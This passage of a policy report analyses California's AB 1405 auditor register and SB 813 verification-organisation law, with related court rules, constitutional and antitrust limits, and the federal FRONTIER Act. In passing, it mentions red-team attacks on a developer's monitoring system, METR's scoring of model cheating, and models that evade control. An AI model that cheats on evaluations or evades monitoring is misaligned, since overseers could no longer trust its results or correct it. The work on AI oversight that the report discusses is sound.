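The monitoring case matters most to reviewers like METR, which has agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Because SB 53 makes a developer comply with its own framework, any control the developer describes there is arguably needed to comply with state law. A developer could therefore expand or narrow the work that falls to registered auditors by choosing what to put in its framework. AB 1405 doesn't define "audit", so a reviewer could also argue that attacking a monitoring system to see whether it works is an evaluation rather than an audit.

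Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier developers in July. California has not done so, but the Illinois law otherwise largely mirrors SB 53. An auditor who checks a developer's controls for Illinois may therefore be checking controls that California also requires.

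Larkspur can't avoid registration by working for free, since the ban covers offering and conducting a covered audit as well as selling one. AB 1405 makes no exception for auditors based elsewhere, so a London firm that audits a San Francisco developer would presumably have to register too. Read literally, the ban also covers a developer's own staff when they audit the controls that California law requires. They couldn't register, because registration is open only to those who assess AI on someone else's behalf, and the independence rules would disqualify employees anyway. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, and GovOps could clarify it by regulation.

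The ban is broader than the one Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405's author, proposed in 2025. Her version covered only audits that a state statute required, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) pointed out that no statute then required AI audits. The enacted version also covers audits that companies choose to have. If the auditors promised under the White House accord are still checking controls in 2029 that California law requires, they will have to register.

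### Getting onto the register

To register, Larkspur sends GovOps its name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it does covered audits, any relevant certifications, and a description of itself in no more than 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure. In it, Larkspur names any standards it applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and gives the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. Larkspur may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets.

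GovOps publishes all this with a registration number, which Larkspur must display on advertisements for covered audits. If anything material changes, Larkspur has 90 days to update its entry. GovOps must also publish a prominent statement that registration is not a state recommendation or endorsement.

The disclaimer is accurate, because nobody at GovOps has to decide whether Larkspur is a good auditor. An auditor with no certifications can leave that line blank. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where appropriate ones exist, and for frontier AI they mostly don't. It also requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but the auditor judges whether its team does. GovOps can later add its own professional standards, which could make registration more like accreditation.

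Registration could be expensive for a small nonprofit. GovOps expected the 2025 version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. AB 1405 forbids GovOps to charge more than its reasonable costs but does not require it to recover them all, so the Legislature could subsidise small auditors.

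### Independence

Suppose a developer asks Larkspur to check whether it has followed its safety framework. One of Larkspur's engineers left the developer eight months ago. If she was materially responsible there for what Larkspur is now auditing, Larkspur can't assign her to the audit until 12 months after she left. Larkspur helped the developer design its monitoring system in the spring, so it can't audit that system at all. During the audit, the developer offers a job to another member of the team. He may not negotiate or accept while he is working on the audit, but he can accept the day after he finishes.

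Larkspur must also refuse a covered audit if it has any interest or relationship, other than reasonable pay for the audit, that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This general rule could apply to a reviewer whose main donor owns shares in the developer, though AB 1405 does not mention donors. Unlike AEF-1, AB 1405 covers recent jobs and pending job offers, but only for covered audits.

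The rule against auditing one's own work may matter most for embedded reviewers. A team that spends months inside a company will notice problems and suggest fixes, and the company may well want its help. If the team materially designs or operates a control, its organisation can't later audit that control. The rule is sensible, but expert reviewers are so few that it could leave a developer with nobody suitable to hire.

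Accounting firms have an easier time complying than Larkspur, which would have to build its compliance system from scratch. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's rules on ethics and on this kind of engagement, and they can satisfy the report rules in much the same way.

### The report and the records

For each covered audit, Larkspur must give the client a signed and dated report that covers:

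- the scope, the objectives, the results and the evidence for them;
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client has followed its own internal safety standards, so far as the audit covers them;
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that Larkspur did not assess and any material gaps in its access.

The last item is the closest AB 1405 comes to addressing access, but it does not require a developer to open its records. If the developer refuses access, Larkspur must record the refusal in its report to the developer. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish that report or send a copy to GovOps. In Illinois, by contrast, the attorney general can see the audit reports, and developers must publish summaries.

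Larkspur keeps the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years. Long after an accident, these records could help a court or an investigator learn what the auditor had seen.

AB 1405 also protects whistleblowers, but only those who work for the auditor. Larkspur may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the state, or punish them for doing so. AB 1405 does not protect a developer's employee who speaks frankly to Larkspur.

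### Removal from the register

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through GovOps' website. GovOps keeps the reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. AB 1405 allows GovOps to investigate but does not require it to. If an auditor has committed a violation, GovOps can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, GovOps must explain why in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. When GovOps finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it informs the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates.

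Removal would end Larkspur's covered audits but not its model evaluations, which don't require registration. If most of its income came from evaluations, the threat of removal would be fairly mild.

AB 1405 is weaker against people who never register. It sets no fine for selling a covered audit without registration, so prosecutors would have to find a penalty in another law. The investigation power it gives GovOps applies to registered auditors. An auditor who ignores the 1 January 2029 deadline may therefore face little threat, although a law firm article on Mondaq correctly warns that there will be no grace period.

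### Becoming an IVO

By 2029 Larkspur may also want the higher status. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that GovOps has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. This is much closer to Larkspur's original work than a covered audit is.

It is less clear whether Larkspur could be an IVO and do nothing else. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. Mondaq describes IVO status as a tier on top of registration, yet SB 813 does not list registration among the criteria for that status. GovOps will have to resolve this when it writes the application rules.

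Larkspur's application must show its qualifications, address the published criteria and include documents that let GovOps check its answers. It must also name the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods Larkspur proposes to use. GovOps must then consider, at a minimum, whether Larkspur can assess risks, has staff with enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it reviews. All this applies to an AI system or model "in operation", a phrase that may or may not cover an unreleased model.

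An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. For instance, Larkspur couldn't take a bonus for a favourable finding. The rule does not stop a disappointed developer from hiring a different IVO the next year.

GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

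- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- lapses in cybersecurity;
- any other conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

Cybersecurity belongs on the list because a reviewer that holds a developer's secrets is an attractive target for hackers. Unlike AB 1405, SB 813 does not guarantee the reviewer notice or a chance to correct problems, though GovOps could add both.

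Starting at least a year after designation, Larkspur would report annually to GovOps and the Legislature. The report would summarise its standards and methods and describe changes to its application details and to any governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. Larkspur could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it would have to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted report for five years. SB 813 does not require the report to include any findings about AI systems, such as whether the models Larkspur reviewed were dangerous.

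For now, the main thing Larkspur would gain from being designated an IVO is the title. SB 813 reserves no work for IVOs. Any evaluator can still test models for dangerous capabilities, and any registered auditor can do covered audits. SB 813 does not require developers to engage an IVO, and the state disclaims endorsement of any AI system or model. A court may treat an audit that met a standard identified under SB 813 as relevant evidence, but the law does not limit this to audits by IVOs. The title could become valuable if customers or other governments start to ask for it, or if California later requires developers to use IVOs.

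### The Governor's earlier deadlines

The statutes gave GovOps plenty of time, but Newsom cut much of it nine days after signing them. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets two earlier dates.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps publishes IVO application rules and criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| GovOps opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
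| Unregistered persons may no longer do covered AI audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |
| GovOps designates the first IVO | None | None |

The order sets 1 December as the registry date. Mondaq gives that date in one passage but 1 May 2027 in another, which is the deadline for the IVO criteria.

The order doesn't change when the ban starts, which leaves a gap of 13 months. If Larkspur registers in December 2027, it must follow the rules about independence, reports and records from then on. Until 2029, an unregistered competitor can sell the same audit without following any of them. Larkspur might still register early so that it can show a registration number on its website, but auditors with weaker safeguards have good reason to wait.

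*Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the order as a response to recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The new dates may be hard to meet because, before GovOps settles the criteria, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and consider existing standards from several professions. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if GovOps misses its dates, the legal deadlines are still those in the statutes. GovOps also had to recommend further changes to state law by 16 November 2026, and *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced the outside experts who would help.

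### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a far more ambitious bill. In early 2025, according to the version summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. Each MRO would have set its own requirements, certified AI models and applications that met them, and revoked the certificates of any that no longer did. This design was close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Fathom sponsored the bill.

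As a reward for certification, nobody could sue over injuries or property damage a model caused while it held a certificate, unless the misconduct was intentional. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the software's developer nor the car company. The staff also expected MROs to lower their standards as they competed for clients.

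Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in spring 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The amended bill would also have required MROs to report on their boards and donors.

The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the MRO scheme, arguing that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that the state should leave approval to a body that had it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and two allied groups thought the bill would force the attorney general to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant met the requirements. They also doubted that any organisation in the country could qualify, except perhaps the bill's sponsor.

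The next version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and the MROs with IVOs. It also removed the presumption of due care, which had been most of a developer's reason to take part. By June 2026 the commission's role had expanded to include writing the standards. A minimum standard would establish whether a system met the requirements of state law. An advanced standard, which IVOs would specialise in applying, would identify systems that went substantially beyond those requirements. The seven commissioners would include two people from AI businesses, an academic expert, representatives of workers and civil society, and the attorney general.

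This was probably the best version in theory, because a public body would at last have described what a safer system looks like, as Hadfield and Clark wanted. But the Chamber of Commerce reasonably objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and cybersecurity. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual procedures for making regulations, with public notice and comment. Committee staff suggested giving the commission more staff and specialist working groups.

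In the final bill, the Legislature dropped the commission and put GovOps in charge of administering SB 813. GovOps was already due to run AB 1405's register and had staff and a place in government, so the state did not have to build a new institution. The Legislature also added the rule against payment by results, the cybersecurity ground for suspension, and the explicit statement that developers need not hire an IVO.

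The biggest loss was the pair of state standards. GovOps must consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, but it does not have to decide how safe an AI system should be. Each applicant proposes its own metrics. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. Two IVOs could make opposite scoring choices like that, reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and both keep their designation.

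Designations also no longer expire. An MRO would have had to seek renewal every three years, while an IVO keeps its status until it gives up the designation or GovOps revokes it. The system therefore relies heavily on GovOps being willing to act against a reviewer it has approved.

Opposition in the Senate disappeared as the bill shrank. Senators passed an earlier version 31 to 7, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. On 30 August 2026 they accepted the Assembly's final changes 37 to 0, according to the official action history on GovBuddy. In his office's statement on the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney said it showed California taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks. California is the first state to do this, but McNerney's original bill would have given private reviewers far more to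 do.

AB 1405 changed less. Two Senate committees approved an earlier version in 2025, by 11 votes to 1 and 11 to 2. The enacted law added a power to remove auditors from the list and a requirement that auditors disclose the limits of their work. It dropped a ban on auditors taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, as well as restrictions on what auditors could disclose about their clients. The law leaves confidentiality to other laws and to the contract between auditor and client.

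### Virginia and the other states

TechNet, a technology trade group, shared the Business Software Alliance's worry about fragmented rules and pointed California's legislators to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing GovOps to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. GovOps must also accept reports written for similar requirements elsewhere if they satisfy California's, so a developer audited in another state might not need a second audit.

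In 2026, Virginia ordered a study, due on 1 November, of an IVO scheme. The study could compare the text of California's laws with the alternatives, but it would have no results to examine, because GovOps does not have to publish even its criteria for IVOs until May 2027.

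## What a review counts for in court, and how the law limits private reviewers

SB 813 began as a bill to protect certified AI developers from nearly all injury lawsuits and became a law under which an audit is one piece of evidence among many. The versions in between show how much a favourable review can count in court. A legislature that wants to offer developers or reviewers more than California did will also face constitutional limits and antitrust law.

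### One injury claim under four rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to catch dangerous combinations of drugs. The system misses one, and a customer named Ruth suffers kidney failure. She sues the developer for negligence. A state-recognised reviewer had approved the system, and the approval was still valid when she was injured.

Ruth normally has the burden of proof. She must persuade a jury that, more likely than not, the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. Nobody intended to hurt her. Her best evidence is a test log showing that the developer's engineers knew the system sometimes missed this combination and released it anyway. The table is ordered from the weakest protection for the developer to the strongest.

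| Effect of the review | Where it appeared in SB 813 | Who must show what | Ruth's claim, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The law enacted in September 2026 | Ruth must prove carelessness; the jury weighs the audit with everything else | Goes to the jury |
| Rebuttable presumption | The version of May 2025 | The court assumes the developer took care until Ruth produces evidence that it didn't; she must then prove carelessness as usual | Goes to the jury |
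| Affirmative defence | The version of March 2025 | The developer must prove that the certificate was valid; Ruth must then prove intentional misconduct | Almost certainly fails |
| Immunity | No version, formally | The developer need only show that the immunity covers it | Fails, usually before trial |

Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an audit that followed a standard GovOps has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. The burden of proof stays with Ruth. The rule adds little to existing law. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the shield, pointed out in 2025 that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. The new rule mainly stops a judge from excluding the audit as irrelevant.

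Ruth can use the rule too, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant whether or not the audit went well. If the auditor's report had warned about missed combinations, it would be some of her best evidence, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against commissioning an audit at all. SB 813 offers some reassurance, because failing to meet an identified standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

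The presumption of May 2025 would have helped developers a little more. Ruth could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Senator Thomas Umberg said at the April hearing that once a plaintiff has evidence that the model fell below the standard of care, "you're off to the races", according to CalMatters's transcript. The log would give Ruth that evidence. Without it she would probably lose, but she would probably lose under the ordinary rule too, because she has to prove carelessness either way.

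The presumption would have mattered most to plaintiffs with no inside evidence, who ask a jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. Such cases could be common with AI, because the developer holds most of the records that explain a failure. Leora Gershenzon of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) told the hearing that even a presumption would make it harder for plaintiffs to prove their case. She was right, though the presumption would have been a much smaller obstacle than the shield it replaced. Senate Appropriations Committee staff expected it to make trials more complex, with court staff costing about $10,500 for each eight-hour day.

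An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true, but the defendant has to prove the facts behind it, which can be difficult. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer only had to prove that a certificate was in force when Ruth was injured. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called it "near total immunity", which is a fair description of its effect.

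The shield was also broader than the presumption in two ways. It protected anyone sued over a certified system, including the pharmacy chain, while the presumption protected only the developer. It would also have blocked claims that don't depend on carelessness, which a presumption of care would not defeat. In California, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, though courts are still working out when an AI system counts as a product.

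A developer with formal immunity would not even have to argue over a certificate in court. *S. 2081* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability, mainly in return for publishing documentation about their systems. The bill does not rely on outside reviewers.

None of these rules protects the reviewer. Ruth might also try to sue it, as patients in Europe sued a certifier over faulty breast implants.

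### A reason to volunteer

The Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection to SB 813 in 2025 was that its shield would reward businesses for not investigating the dangers of the certified systems they used, because they would lose their protection only through intentional misconduct. Developers would also have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Committee staff argued that the bill would in effect set a maximum level of safety, whereas SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum.

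They also worried that the shield would conflict with other laws. A separate bill would let families sue over companion chatbots that encouraged suicide, but the shield could have blocked those suits if the chatbot ran on a certified application. CITED and two allied groups added that a certificate would still protect a developer after the attorney general had begun removing the reviewer that issued it.

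Senator Akilah Weber Pierson said that hospitals had adopted AI tools that seemed unbiased and discovered the bias much later in their own patient data. She asked how long a certificate would last, and found no answer in the bill. Senator McNerney replied that each certificate would apply to a dated version of a product. A witness for the bill said that reviewers' standards would include monitoring and incident reports. Weber Pierson did not vote, and the committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0.

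The sponsors answered that certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to seek it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told the committee that the bill would give companies an incentive to "do the hard work upfront". McNerney said the presumption would give them legal certainty about what they had to do, and that certification would open markets to them. Committee staff thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive.

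There is some evidence for the sponsors' view. Pillsbury advised its clients to build certification into their legal defence and insurance planning. After McNerney removed the presumption, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Senate floor analysis of January 2026. But TechNet had also opposed the bill when it contained the shield. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the final version, which offers almost no legal reward, and they already pay for outside reviews or give reviewers access. The largest developers apparently don't need a liability shield to accept review, but smaller companies might, because they face less public pressure.

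Lawmakers added the evidence rule to SB 813 only in July 2026, through amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Connecticut chose a similar rule that year for a pilot programme of up to five IVOs, which runs from July 2027 to June 2030. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026), a developer may use its verification as evidence only against private claims for injury or property damage, and only for the risk that the IVO was approved to check. The developer may not use it against the attorney general or a state agency. California's rule has no such exception, so a developer could use its audit as evidence when the state sues.

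Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a company also loses the benefit if it acts recklessly, misleads the IVO about something material, or fails to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition is a good idea because it gives the IVO some leverage after the review, which California's rule does not.

Fathom called Connecticut's evidence rule "a meaningful market incentive". CBIA, the state's main business association, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot offers no "true legal safe harbor" and could lead to compulsory verification. Connecticut will evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, including how many companies took part, which will be the first real test of whether this modest reward is enough to draw companies in.

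### Private bodies and public power

A reviewer whose certificate can defeat a lawsuit has some of the power of a court or regulator. The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and the private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal to set maximum working hours for the whole industry if they reached an agreement with representatives of more than half the miners. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let large producers impose rules on competitors with opposing interests.

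Congress then passed a new coal law, and the Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Under the new law, boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission set them and could approve, reject or change any proposal. The ruling allowed the industry to do much of the work on prices as long as the government made the decision.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that the government may need to do little to supervise a private body whose work it relies on. A private company estimates the quarterly needs of a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set a charge on telecoms companies. If the FCC takes no action within 14 days, the estimate stands. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by 6 votes to 3 because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which could revise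 its figures. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that private nondelegation, which limits the government's power to delegate to private bodies, was a valid separate doctrine.

The law is less settled for private bodies that enforce rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority drafts and enforces racing rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the scheme unconstitutional because the FTC could reject the Authority's rules but not change them. Congress soon gave the FTC that power. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the revised scheme, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit still objected to the Authority's enforcement powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' 2024 decisions and told both courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*.

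The closest case to an AI reviewer with a veto is probably *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, wanted to expel Alpine, which would have put the firm out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Alpine was likely to succeed with its nondelegation argument and temporarily barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the case.

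These cases do little to restrict an AI reviewer that only advises. METR could tell a federal agency that a model was dangerous, and the agency could rely heavily on METR's work, as long as an official was free to decide otherwise.

A private reviewer exercises public power if its certificates decide lawsuits, but not if they only influence customers. The March 2025 version of SB 813 looked vulnerable to legal challenge for this reason. Each reviewer would have written its own certification plan, the attorney general could not have modified the plan, and courts would have had to honour the certificates. The Fifth Circuit found a similar weakness in the first horse-racing scheme. A certificate that only creates a presumption is easier to defend, because a judge can consider contrary evidence.

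The constitutional rule about Congress's lawmaking power doesn't bind California directly, but *Carter Coal* also relied on due process, which binds the states. California has its own limits on delegation too. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court required the legislature to settle fundamental policy itself and to provide safeguards against abuse. CITED made a similar argument against SB 813, objecting that legislators left private bodies to achieve "acceptable mitigation of risk" without explaining what it meant. The enacted law largely avoids the problem, since an IVO's findings are not binding.

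A reviewer that could block a model's release would need the closest supervision. Like expelling a broker, blocking a release stops a company from doing business before any official has considered the matter. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a federal law would be legally safer if the reviewer recommended the block and an agency imposed it. But the agency might act too slowly, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. The agency could deal with this by ordering a short hold as soon as the reviewer warned it, then deciding the case properly.

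### Registration and free speech

AB 1405 bars unregistered people from doing covered AI audits. An audit produces a written judgement about a company, and the First Amendment protects publishing such judgements. A newspaper investigating whether OpenAI followed its safety framework would arguably be doing a covered audit, but it couldn't register because it has no client.

Opponents of such a requirement would have good precedents. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled for a union leader who had not registered as an organiser, as Texas required, before giving a speech inviting workers to join. Oregon fined Mats Järlström $500 after he publicly criticised the formula for timing yellow traffic lights and called himself an engineer. He had an engineering degree but no state licence. In 2018 a federal court ruled that Oregon's restriction on the title "engineer" violated the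 First Amendment. A researcher who criticises a developer's safety controls is in much the same position as Järlström.

California could reply that it is regulating a service. States license accountants to audit financial statements, even though an audit opinion consists entirely of words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a general category with less protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, relied on that distinction in *Crownholm v. Moore* (2024) when it rejected a free speech challenge to state licensing rules from a business that sold site plans without a surveyor's licence.

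In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about an investment newsletter, Justice Byron White suggested a way to distinguish professional practice from speech. Someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client is practising a profession, while someone who offers the same opinions to the public is speaking or publishing. On this view, California could probably require registration from a firm that sells compliance audits to developers. It would probably lose in court if it tried to silence a newspaper, an academic or a nonprofit that investigated a developer on its own initiative.

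A charity that pays a reviewer to check a developer's compliance and publish the results would be a harder case, because the reviewer has a client but the client wants to inform the public. GovOps could prevent the dispute by stating that the ban covers only work done for the company under audit or for someone who will rely on the audit privately. Until it does, small reviewers may avoid lawful criticism because they can't afford a court case over whether the ban applies to them.

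AB 1405 does not apply to most model evaluations, which makes it much easier to defend in court than a law that required a licence to test a public model and publish the results.

### Hydrolevel and the power to set standards

Antitrust law applies to private standard setters because a safety standard can shut a competitor out of the market. The classic case is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published safety codes for boilers, and most states had written parts of them into law. Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low and, unlike the leading product, had a time delay.

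An executive at the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant code. He and the subcommittee's chairman worked on a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might not be safe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

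The Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage ASME to stop people from misusing its reputation.

An IVO could get into similar trouble. It proposes its own metrics and methods, and many of the people qualified to design them have worked for an AI developer. Suppose an adviser with ties to one developer shapes a test so that a rival's safeguards will fail, and the rival loses customers. The rival could sue the IVO even if the IVO's managers knew nothing about it. Failing a product on an honest test doesn't create the same problem, because antitrust law doesn't require reviewers to approve everyone. IVOs should therefore record who designed each test and why, and have someone uninvolved handle complaints.

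State designation would probably not protect the IVO from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an official state board, if controlled by people working in the market it regulates, is immune only when the state actively supervises it. GovOps will designate IVOs, but SB 813 does not require it to approve their individual tests or findings. GovOps' own working groups carry less antitrust risk, even though they include engineers from competing AI companies, because GovOps decides which of their suggestions to adopt.

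Congress has reduced the damages that some organisations can face under *Hydrolevel*. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, but a 2004 law limits this to actual losses for standards bodies that notify the federal government of their work. The law covers voluntary standards developed through an open, balanced process. An IVO that writes its tests privately with a few experts may not qualify.

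## Mandatory review by licensed private bodies or by a government agency

No developer has to hire one of California's IVOs. Legislators who want to make review compulsory disagree about who should do it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed private reviewer, and a California state report of November 2026 recommends something similar. A rival bill would send new models for review to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign computers and communications. The European Union already lets its own regulator test models.

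### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives groups these developers by their revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months, including those of their affiliates. The duties in each row of the table apply in addition to those in the rows above it.

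| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO |

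Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly belong in the last row, so they would need two kinds of outside review. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and an IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit and still get an unfavourable report from its IVO. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must have shown that it is competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

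The thresholds depend on both AI spending and revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, argues that tying the duties to AI spending spares startups (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office). But because of the revenue test, a lab that had spent $20 billion on a dangerous model and sold nothing would need neither an IVO nor an annual audit, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue.

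A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

### Benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit cyberattacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

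Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $500 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, a little below the values that US agencies commonly use, those deaths are valued at $100 billion, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. Most people would probably still want the developer to reduce the risk of a pandemic.

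The test is also too lenient for very useful models. If a model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the developer can skip a cheap safeguard that would have halved the risk. A better rule would require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it would probably prevent.

No reviewer can estimate the chance of a pandemic very precisely, so IVOs might rely on their general judgement of the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act also leaves open how to value a life and whether the developer's profits count as benefits. Unless the Under Secretary settles these questions by regulation, two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer is doing enough. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, but the bill leaves much of that decision to private reviewers.

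### Getting and losing a federal licence

An applicant for a licence sends the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes and check that the developer makes them, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.

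No applicant can honestly promise to ensure that. METR did not consider any of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and an IVO can't force a developer to take its advice. An Under Secretary who read the requirement literally would license nobody. The developers' duty would then never begin, because their deadline is one year after the first licence goes to an IVO with room for a client. Congress could fix this by requiring the best available methods instead.

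The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan, or uses methods that technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to list every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

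In return, the licence protects the IVO from lawsuits. If a model that it assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they have clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. They cannot sue it for property damage, however large. The bill gives developers no such immunity. The sponsors may have had little choice but to protect IVOs, since a small nonprofit could hardly buy insurance against a catastrophe. But the immunity leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only check on a careless reviewer.

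Congress would also get some warning if the market failed. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept others out, and how independent they were from the AI industry.

### From a bad report to an emergency order

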